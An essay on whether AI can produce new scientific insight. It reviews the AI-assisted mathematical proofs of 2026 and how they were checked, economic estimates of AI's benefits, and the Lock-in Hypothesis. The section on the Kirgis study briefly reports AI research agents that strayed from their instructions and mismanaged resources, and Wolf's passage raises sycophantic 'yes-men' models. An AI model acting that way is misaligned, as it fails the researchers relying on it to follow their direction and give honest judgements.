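In February 2025 the AI researcher Cole Wyeth wrote that language models had never proved a theorem anyone cared about or produced a new insight in any science. Other researchers looked for counterexamples, and one came from the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who engineers T cells, the immune cells that attack tumours. These cells often become exhausted inside solid tumours. Unutmaz described the problem and his experimental system to o1-pro, an OpenAI model, and told it to take inspiration from battle royale games, in which players fight until one is left. Its ninth idea was to put T cells through increasingly hard challenges and watch the time between them, because stimulating the cells too often might be what exhausts them. Unutmaz thought this idea was better than anything earlier models had given him.

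Sceptics pointed out that he had posed the problem, chosen the experimental system and supplied the analogy himself, and that a specialist who reads ten suggestions will probably like one of them. A program that printed random words would eventually produce an insight too, but could not recognise it. The sceptics wanted to know whether a model could find and recognise insights without help, about as often as scientists do. Wyeth added that many small advances need not amount to a conceptual advance.

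One participant asked why the examples came from biology, where ideas are slow to test, rather than mathematics, where a program can check a proof. Most of the evidence since then has come from mathematics. How much each result counts against Wyeth depends on who chose the problem, which earlier ideas the system used, how people checked the answer and whether anyone understands it.

### The Erdős problems

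The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, lists on a website. GPT-5 found published papers that already contained the answers to ten of them. Bloom had marked these problems as open only because he didn't know of the papers. Finding them was useful, but in October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that the model had solved the problems itself.

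On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points, spaced one unit apart, has 180 such pairs, because each of its ten rows and ten columns contains nine. Shrinking the grid can give more, because points in many different directions then lie exactly one unit from each other. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the best grids, and the model showed that some do. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

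Erdős had chosen the problem, and the model drew on what other people had proved. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he thought no human should receive credit for the solution itself. Similarly, a mathematician who proves a theorem with a colleague's lemma cites the colleague and keeps the credit for the theorem.

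### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. One is to determine whether these equations can break down, meaning that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly would reach infinite speed in a finite time.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents had found an example of a fluid breaking down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the company's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents, which ran on a model that the public could not use. In the example, a smooth outside force pushes the fluid, which the institute's official wording allows. The example therefore answers the prize question, but it leaves open whether a fluid can break down without such a force.

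Other people were close to the same result. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working on the problem in his own time, posted papers showing that certain fluid equations break down under a smooth force. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

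The agents had also written their proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a mathematical argument. This gave mathematicians confidence in the result before they could follow it. But a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed on 6 October that the Lean code does not match the proof in OpenAI's paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still believes the code solves the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs.

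If so, Lean has verified a different proof from the one people have been trying to read. The theorem could still be true, since one valid proof is enough, but a mathematician who learns a technique from the paper cannot rely on Lean's check as evidence that it works.

### The October results

OpenAI released hundreds more results on 6 October. Reported counts range from 372 problems to 706 results. One result stood out to number theorists because it came close to the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics.

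The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. Prime numbers become rarer further along the number line, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any number x. The inputs where the zeta function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how far off the formula can be. If θ is the largest real part that these zeros reach or approach, the error grows roughly like x^θ. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that θ is 1/2, the smallest value possible. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that θ is less than 1.

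There are about 4 × 10^97 primes up to 10^100. The formula gets roughly the first 46 digits of that count right if θ is 1/2, but would get about seven right if θ were 0.9. Until October, nobody could rule out that θ is 1, in which case the error would not shrink in this way at all.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists have worked out how this proof works, unlike other recent proofs by AI. It combines old concepts in a way nobody had noticed, though number theorists had long expected a proof to need new ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who had pioneered some of the techniques with Maksym Radziwiłł, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Radziwiłł said that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

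On 26 October OpenAI announced results in three more areas. In mathematics, it claimed to have proved the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a puzzle about turning a needle round in as little space as possible. Mathematicians had already proved it in up to three dimensions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI claimed proofs of both this and Stein's restriction conjecture in every dimension. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the manuscript proves Sogge's local smoothing conjecture, a statement about waves that mathematicians already knew would imply the other two.

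Another result, published by OpenAI, is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common belief on which hundreds of papers rely. The computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis are now helping to examine the disproof. The hypothesis concerns puzzles in which n yes-or-no variables must satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. Better algorithms reduce this to about 1.3^n, which for 1,000 variables is still a number with 114 digits. The hypothesis is that the base cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. If it is false, there is an algorithm with a base of 1.01, which would reduce the figure for 1,000 variables to about 21,000, though the algorithm's fixed overheads could still make it useless.

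OpenAI handled the physics result differently, keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five outside physicists examined it. The result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces and whose predictions are extremely accurate. One of the Millennium problems asks mathematicians to prove that the theory exists, meaning its equations make sense without approximations, and that it has a mass gap, meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence part.

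Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, complained in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) that the announcement did not make clear what OpenAI had proved. The group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on its releases called for the details immediately. On 10 November the five physicists said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, states the right problem. They published the code but not the written proof, which they said they did not claim to fully understand.

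The proof extends methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, though it was enormously complex. He believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the model contributed labour and persistence more than a new direction. Witten thinks nobody has provided a similar starting point for the mass gap, and he guesses a proof is far off. If AI systems solved the mass gap problem soon, that would be better evidence that they can find a direction for themselves.

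### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper.

Few people had expected this. Superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI. In October the mathematician Terence Tao had said that current AI could not make progress on the Riemann hypothesis, and suggested 2050 as the year when people and machines might make further progress together.

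#### How the proof works, as far as anyone can tell

Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. The method counts the solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial can have repeated zeros, such as the double zero of x² at 0, but the number of zeros, counted with repeats, cannot exceed its degree. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a tenfold zero at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

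Stepanov used derivatives to show that a zero is repeated, but whole numbers have no equivalent of derivatives. Alpöge's replacement is a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Sources differ on who found it. Hindustan Times credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with working out how long it had to be, while Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) credits Claude with the whole step.

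Alpöge's own description may not help, because he relied on a machine-written summary and warned that it might make no sense. An expert who wrote to Quanta Magazine agreed, and said the code was the only reason to take the note seriously.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since set out the argument in 15 steps. According to the Czech report *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* on Root.cz, one central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. With whole numbers, for example, a number divisible by 2^20 is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size, so proving that it is smaller than a million proves that it is zero.

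#### What the checkers checked

Reports from 20 November say nobody outside had confirmed the proof. Most of the checks took a day, though Hindustan Times had expected them to take weeks. Alpöge's files contain a theorem with the name of the Riemann hypothesis, but a programmer can give any name to any statement. Someone could define "RiemannHypothesis" as 1 + 1 = 2 and prove that in code without errors, or assume the hypothesis and then deduce it in one line.

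Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, tested for both problems on the day of the announcement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed that it proves the definition in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean. In ordinary notation, this says:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

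One independent checker checked the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic programming tool, so Claude helped to test its own proof. This is less of a concern because the verdict came from ordinary programs rather than from Claude, and dozens of other people repeated the compilation and got identical output.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof are correct. Lean itself could contain an error, but several teams have written checkers in different programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Two of the checkers also have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if set theory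 is sound.

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version of only 76,000 lines on 25 November. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein finished checking it the next day and found no errors. Both versions also cover a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. On 29 November Axiom Math announced an extension to further functions. Its code assumes three outside results, and by 30 November nobody had confirmed that it states them correctly.

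In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the institute wrote the prize rules before AI could do such work. The latest reports agree that computers have checked the proof in several ways but people have not. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said that no human yet fully understands it.

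#### Who deserves the credit

Alpöge had planned to work on the hypothesis since he was a student. He chose the approach and steered Claude towards it. A timeline that he says Claude compiled covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Quanta Magazine likewise wrote that this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, seemed to need an expert's guidance. The proof is therefore good evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but weaker evidence of what the model could have done alone.

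A person may have solved the problem too. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a draft of about 900 pages by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, partly because he feared that a model might use his ideas in somebody else's proof. He said the draft, which takes a completely different approach, was not ready to circulate. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, considers it credible and sees no major gaps, but mathematicians are still checking it.

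### Results, methods and concepts

Wyeth's statement about theorems is no longer true. Several of these results answer questions that mathematicians had cared about for decades, and the answers appeared nowhere in human practice. If the sceptic's argument is read narrowly, so that human practice means only what people have already written down, a system that learned from it has gone beyond it. However, these systems learned by more than imitation. Their makers also train models by reinforcement, and Lean lets a model reject its failed attempts.

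It is less clear whether AI systems have discovered new methods. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture used advanced mathematics developed by people, the Yang–Mills proof continued Balaban's programme, and the quasi-Riemann proof combined known techniques. The chain of theta lifts is a stronger candidate for a new method, because it does something nobody had managed to do for whole numbers. But number theorists have used theta lifts for decades, and Stepanov's strategy dates from 1969. So far, the proof looks combinational in Boden's terms.

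In March, Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. A connection now seems more likely, because Rubinstein's account links prime numbers to elliptic curves, which belong to a different part of number theory. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure how widely such proofs range across mathematics. With Claude's help, he sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The five were the Riemann proof, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and three that people had found. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields.

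Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, sorted the steps automatically, partly by file name. Some of the breadth may also come from detours. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length of a written version at 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that most of it is unnecessary. Alpöge had earlier claimed more than 250,000 pages, but he later admitted that figure was a joke. The shorter version of the proof has less than 0.5% as many lines, and a map of it might look quite different.

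Still, a wide range would fit how these models learn, because a model can train on most of the literature across all fields, which is more than any mathematician can read. If two papers in distant fields together imply a theorem, people may take decades to notice because few of them read both. The sceptic's third premise is that some problems need ideas from outside human practice. Many mathematicians thought the Riemann hypothesis was one of those problems, but so far it looks as if the ideas it needed already existed in human mathematics.

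Nobody has yet identified a new concept in any of these proofs. There is good evidence that a proof contains none only for the quasi-Riemann proof, which experts have read. The code of the others could contain a useful concept that nobody has named. On Harry Collins's view of scientific language, mathematicians would have to find that concept, name it and start using it together.

### Proofs that nobody understands

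Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) pairs this remark with a lecture in which Tao urged mathematicians to care less about being first to prove a theorem and more about digesting proofs. Tao wants them to look for the right proof of a theorem, which is often not the first one found.

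Two written versions of the Riemann proof, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, appeared within ten days, and Rubinstein has published an incomplete account of 265 pages. AI helped write all three. By the end of November, no human had independently reviewed either of the two longer versions in full.

*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) argues that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that definition, nobody has yet proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI. Mathematicians do usually want more from a proof than to know that a result is true, but knowing that is also valuable. Many results in number theory assume the hypothesis or its generalised version, and those that need only what Lean has checked are now theorems.

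### Why mathematics may be a special case

Unlike a medical treatment, a proof is quick to check and needs no new measurements. Experts had also agreed on precise statements of the problems long before. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the intelligence these proofs require does not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming.

A more modest example comes from biology. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program* reports that Google's Co-Scientist took two days to produce a hypothesis that a team at Imperial College London had already spent years establishing. The team had chosen the question, and New Scientist later reported that the system had received one of the team's earlier papers, which contained an important part of the answer.

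Robin, an AI system from the non-profit FutureHouse, proposed the glaucoma drug ripasudil as a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, which damages sight. Human researchers ran the laboratory experiments. Only trials on patients can show whether the drug works for this disease.

Controlled studies give a fairer picture than lists of successes, which leave out failed attempts. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford ran two such studies on research ideas about language models. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), experts rated ideas without knowing whether a model or another expert had written them, and they judged the model's ideas more novel. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers then rated the finished projects. The model's ideas fell much further in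 score than the experts' ideas, and on many measures the experts' ideas scored higher.

An idea can look original on paper but turn out to be less useful in practice, so anyone who judged the models by the first stage alone would have overrated them. However, the study used models from 2024 and covered only one field.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on whole research projects. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the findings. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. For each question, they reviewed the literature, wrote the code, ran the experiments and produced a paper.

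The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the AI agents' results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents could do the engineering, but they misjudged what was worth publishing, responded unimaginatively when a design had flaws, and were bad at abandoning approaches that weren't working. They also managed their resources poorly and strayed from their instructions.

Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents also ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than the models that produced the autumn's proofs. But the failures are to be expected where no program can check the answer. Lean reports an error when a proof contains a false step, whereas an agent that designs a weak experiment still gets a result and has to recognise for itself that the result is not worth much.

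## How much could an AI improve human life without inventing anything?

If the sceptic is right, a machine that learns from people can only apply what people already know. The proofs of 2026 make this hard to believe about mathematics, but assuming it shows how much of an AI's benefit to people depends on invention. Though such a machine could not cure the hospital's incurable patient, it could still help the much larger number of people whose illness or poverty somebody elsewhere already knows how to relieve.

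### Russell's estimate

Russell asked what general-purpose AI would be worth if it gave everyone on Earth a living standard that people in a rich country would consider respectable. He set this, somewhat arbitrarily, at the level of someone better off than 88% of Americans. World output would have to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year.

The extra $674 trillion would arrive every year from then on. Economists discount future income, because people value a dollar later less than a dollar now. At a discount rate of 5%, the value today of the whole stream, in trillions of dollars, is

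674 / 0.05 = 13,480

or about $13.5 quadrillion. Russell puts it at $9.4 quadrillion if the change takes ten years to phase in, and $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty.

Russell assumes that machines could improve human life by using existing methods more effectively and on a larger scale, without further revolutionary technology. Building a bridge today takes specialists from many disciplines and layers of contractors to organise them. In his scenario, anyone could call on a whole organisation of software agents and robots with all of humanity's knowledge and skills. He sets politics and economics aside, but he accepts that companies or countries might hoard the technology. He also expects land, human attention and perhaps raw materials to become relatively more expensive.

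Spreading American methods everywhere would not be enough to reach Russell's figure. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what AI could achieve if all goes well, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts output per person in the United States at about $75,000 a year. If each of the world's roughly eight billion people produced that much, the total would be $600 trillion, a fifth less than Russell's figure, so Americans would have to produce more too. Robots might make that possible by doing work that is now too expensive. But some things a well-off American buys, such as a house in the most sought-after part of town, cannot be made available to everyone.

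### Known remedies that do not reach people

History partly supports Russell. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but health workers did not eradicate the disease until the 1970s. For most of those 180 years, people had the central idea but lacked the organisation to use it everywhere, though later inventions such as a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat also helped. Children still die of dehydration from diarrhoea, though doctors have known since the 1960s that a drink of water, sugar and salts can prevent it. Measles, pneumonia and malaria also kill children despite cheap vaccines, drugs and bed nets.

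Amodei also points out that many existing health measures have not reached the whole world. He thinks AI could plan eradication campaigns better than people do and improve the delivery of medicines, neither of which requires a new medicine. Some health charities already achieve far more than others, and he hopes AI-assisted efforts would achieve more still.

The share of the income gap that an AI could close is harder to estimate. Output per person in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000, and the average American produces more than 37 times as much. Some of that difference comes from methods that an AI could teach. But a farmer who learns about a better seed still needs money to buy it, a road to the market and officials who don't take the profit. Amodei is less confident that AI can reduce poverty than that it can invent technology, partly because of corruption and weak institutions. People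 may also refuse an effective treatment because they distrust it.

Adoption is sometimes fast. Amodei notes that mobile phones spread quickly across sub-Saharan Africa through ordinary markets. But a family can buy a phone on its own, whereas a sewer needs a city government that will build and maintain it.

His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20% a year. Half would come from better economic decisions, and half from the spread of technology that AI had helped to develop. In ten years, $2,000 would become about $12,400, roughly China's present level. Reaching the present American level would take another ten years. Several East Asian economies sustained about 10% in the late twentieth century, and at that rate it would take 38 years to get from $2,000 to the American level.

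Invention can also make old knowledge easier to spread. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because patients need treatment every time they catch it, and Amodei expects a single-dose vaccine to make eradication much easier. An AI that could not improve on today's remedies would have to deliver them as they are.

### Why the gain comes to an end

Russell notes that the last tenfold rise in world output per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010. The same rise could happen much faster, but only at growth rates that no large economy has sustained for long:

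| Time to grow tenfold | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|
| 190 years | 1.2% |
| 116 years | 2% |
| 20 years | 12.2% |
| 10 years | 25.9% |

A simple model shows what happens afterwards. Let A be the output per person that the best known methods would allow if everyone used them, and let u be the fraction of it that the world actually achieves. Then

output per person = A × u

By Russell's figures, u is now about 0.1. A machine that spreads known methods raises u, and output can grow very quickly while u rises. But u cannot exceed 1. Once everyone uses the best methods, output grows only as fast as A does, which depends on how fast people find better methods.

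The United States gives a rough idea of that pace, because it already uses most of the best methods. *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) puts American growth at a fairly steady 2% a year for 150 years. A world that grew tenfold in 20 years would then slow to about 2% a year, and at that rate the next tenfold rise would take 116 years.

A higher level of output is valuable even if growth doesn't last. If one world grows tenfold in 20 years and then at 2% a year, another that grows at 3% a year from the start would take about 195 years to overtake it. Nobody alive today would be better off in the second world, though their distant descendants would.

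Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, is known for models that explain what determines the growth of A. In a simple version,

growth rate of A = R / A^β

where R is the amount of research effort and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose β is 2 and growth is 2% a year. When A has doubled, researchers need four times the effort to keep growth at 2%, so research effort has to rise by about 4% every year.

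Suppose research effort suddenly becomes ten times larger, then resumes growing at 4%. Growth in A jumps from 2% to 20%, then falls as A rises and ideas become harder to find. Growth eventually returns to 2%, with A √10, or about 3.2, times as high as it would otherwise have been. Only faster growth in research effort would permanently raise the growth rate.

The sceptic's ceiling is a little less rigid than it seems, because a machine with no ideas of its own could still increase human research effort by running laboratories and by educating children who would otherwise never have become scientists. But the number of people limits how far that effort can grow. If machines could do research themselves, engineers could keep adding more of them. With β still at 2, research effort that grew by 20% a year would eventually make A grow by 10% a year, for as long as people could keep expanding the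 effort.

Some problems would remain even if u reached 1. Amodei writes that the average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so giving today's drugs to everyone who needs them would leave most patients with advanced cancer little better off. Biologists do not fully understand what causes Alzheimer's disease, and no drug stops people from ageing. An AI that invented nothing could offer people with these conditions little beyond the best known method.

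### Amodei and Wolf on breakthroughs

Amodei does not accept the sceptic's assumption. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He guesses that they would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

He says that biology makes about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries arguably account for more than half of its progress. He thinks that with enough talented researchers, the field could make them ten times as often. He points out that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. The discoveries also often come years later than they could have, and from small projects that few others thought promising. He does not expect a hundredfold increase, because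 some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Thomas Wolf, co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, replied in 2025 with *The Einstein AI model*, in which he expected "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. He had been an excellent student, but as a doctoral researcher he was shocked to find that, apart from useless variations, all his ideas were already in books. He thinks AI models have the same weakness. Their makers test them on hard questions with known answers, whereas Copernicus made his breakthrough by doubting what every textbook of his time taught.

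Amodei and Wolf both use the gene-editing technique CRISPR as an example. Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses. Both men write that scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei treats this delay as evidence that cleverer researchers would have seen it sooner, while Wolf argues it shows that progress depends on questioning what everyone takes for granted.

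The history of CRISPR doesn't fit either account well. Biologists found an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA in 1987, but didn't work out that it was part of an immune system until the mid-2000s. In 2012 they first showed that the system could be programmed to cut DNA. Much of the delay went into experiments to find out what the pattern did. A genius with access to everything published by 1990 would still have needed those experiments, though perhaps fewer of them.

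Amodei's point about repeat discoverers is also weaker than he suggests. A scientist who makes one major discovery usually gets more money, better equipment and stronger students, all of which make a second discovery more likely.

Part of Wolf's case is now out of date. He wrote that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, but the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis combined old concepts in a way that nobody had noticed. He expected models to write elegant proofs soon, but said he would not count them as paradigm shifts. He would be impressed by a machine that invented a game as good as Go, and Fortune (2025) reports that he compared this to asking a truly original question in science. By that standard, no AI system has yet produced a breakthrough.

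But Amodei's forecast does not require machines to meet that standard. If most of the coming century's medicine depends on better microscopes, more precise gene editing and links between papers that no single person has read, a system could supply much of it without overturning established theory. Wolf and Amodei could therefore both be right, Wolf about the next Copernicus and Amodei about much of biology. Wolf also agrees that obedient models make very good assistants, and Russell's estimate mostly depends on everyone having a good assistant.

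### Bottlenecks

Even a highly creative machine has to wait for the slower parts of the work, which Jones calls weak links. Someone with a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as a user in the 1970s, but is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Computers calculate almost instantly, but as Jones observes, people still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

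Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of thinking and design and six years of experiments and trials. If AI did all the thinking in no time, the project would still take six years, so it would go only 1.67 times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Even if k is infinite, s must reach 90% before the whole project goes ten times faster. This is why Jones expects large gains only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so in a similar model of the whole economy, an unlimited supply of software would make the country only about 2% richer.

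Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that in the American economy the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. After a machine replaces a worker, productivity at the task therefore keeps growing at the machine's faster rate. With a three-point lead, the ratio of machine to worker productivity doubles about every 23 years. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

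Forecasts based on this reasoning look very low to people who expect rapid progress in AI. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites figures from Jones and Tonetti's paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion becomes detectable only some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's paper. Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by then. Russell's tenfold rise within 20 years would need growth of about 12% a year from the start.

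Even when AI speeds up part of drug discovery, the other steps can limit progress. According to Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, about 10^60 molecules might serve as drugs, and AI is at its best when searching such enormous sets of designs. But researchers must also choose which part of a disease to attack and how. Materials research has a similar problem. AI has proposed 2.2 million new crystal structures, and a laboratory that made and tested 100 a day would need 60 years to test them all.

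Better ideas could partly remove the bottleneck of clinical trials. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and small effects do take far more patients to detect. Suppose half of patients survive without a new drug. If the drug raises survival to 52%, a trial needs about 9,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual standard of evidence. If it raises survival to 90%, about 20 in each group are enough. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, partly because the vaccines worked so well. But a trial still has to last long enough for side effects to appear, and a trial of a drug against ageing might take decades unless biologists find a reliable early sign that the drug works.

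Law and public opinion can also hold back inventions that work, and Amodei gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples. He expects a sufficiently intelligent system to eventually find ways around many bottlenecks, such as by developing lab tests to replace animal experiments. Whether growth follows his forecast or the economists' therefore depends less on how intelligent the machines are than on how much of the remaining work they can take over, and how soon.

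An AI that only applied known methods would avoid some of these delays, because known drugs have already passed their trials. It would still need factories, nurses and the trust of patients.

### Aims that may be wrong

What a machine can achieve also depends on its aims. If it learns its aims from people, it may learn their mistakes too.

Ending slavery was one of the greatest improvements in human life, and it needed no new technology. The idea was already on record in Britain's American colonies by 1688, when four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery. But most people with property and power in the colonies accepted slavery, so a value-learning machine that served their preferences in 1700 would have helped the plantations run efficiently, and one that followed the majority view would have ignored the Quakers.

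A machine that gave equal weight to enslaved people's preferences would have reached a different conclusion, but the people able to build it would probably not have counted those preferences. So a machine can inherit mistakes about whose preferences matter as well as about what people prefer. Nobody can confidently list today's mistakes of this kind, because people tend to recognise them only afterwards.

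*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that language models could make such mistakes harder to correct. A model learns beliefs from what people write and repeats them to its users. The users become more confident in those beliefs, and later models learn from what these users write.

Their mathematical version has N − 1 people and one AI, all estimating the same quantity. Each person keeps taking imprecise measurements. At every step, the AI combines everyone's beliefs, and each person combines the AI's answer with their own measurements. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's answer a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means not discounting a belief's stated reliability.

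People in the model make one error. They treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice. Each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old beliefs by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is below 1, the old beliefs fade and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the right answer. If it is above 1, the weight of old beliefs grows exponentially while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens whenever both weights are above 0.1.

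Whether that threshold is low depends on how the AI counts people. If it treats a million users as a million independent witnesses, even a little trust leads to lock-in. If it averages their views, each user gets a weight of one in a million and the number above equals λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to give the AI's answer more weight than the AI claims it deserves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

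They also ran a simulation with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy held an opinion on a disputed question, such as whether a falling population is good for future generations. In every round, the copies consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that had read and summarised all their opinions. On all four questions, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can produce agreement among language models that have instructions about how far to trust an authority. The copies never received new evidence, whereas people have other sources of information.

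For evidence about people, the researchers used 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured how varied the users' own messages were on moral, political and religious subjects, then checked whether the trend in variety turned downwards when a new version replaced an old one.

It did so on their main measure at all three replacements they could study. But over the year, variety on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, the results on all six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two were statistically significant.

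There is some evidence that people's messages became less varied after model updates, but very little evidence that this happened because models repeated people's beliefs back to them. Messages might also have become less varied because a new version changed what people used the chatbot for. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops in variety occurred. Messages can also become less varied without people forming a permanent false belief.

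### Learning how values change

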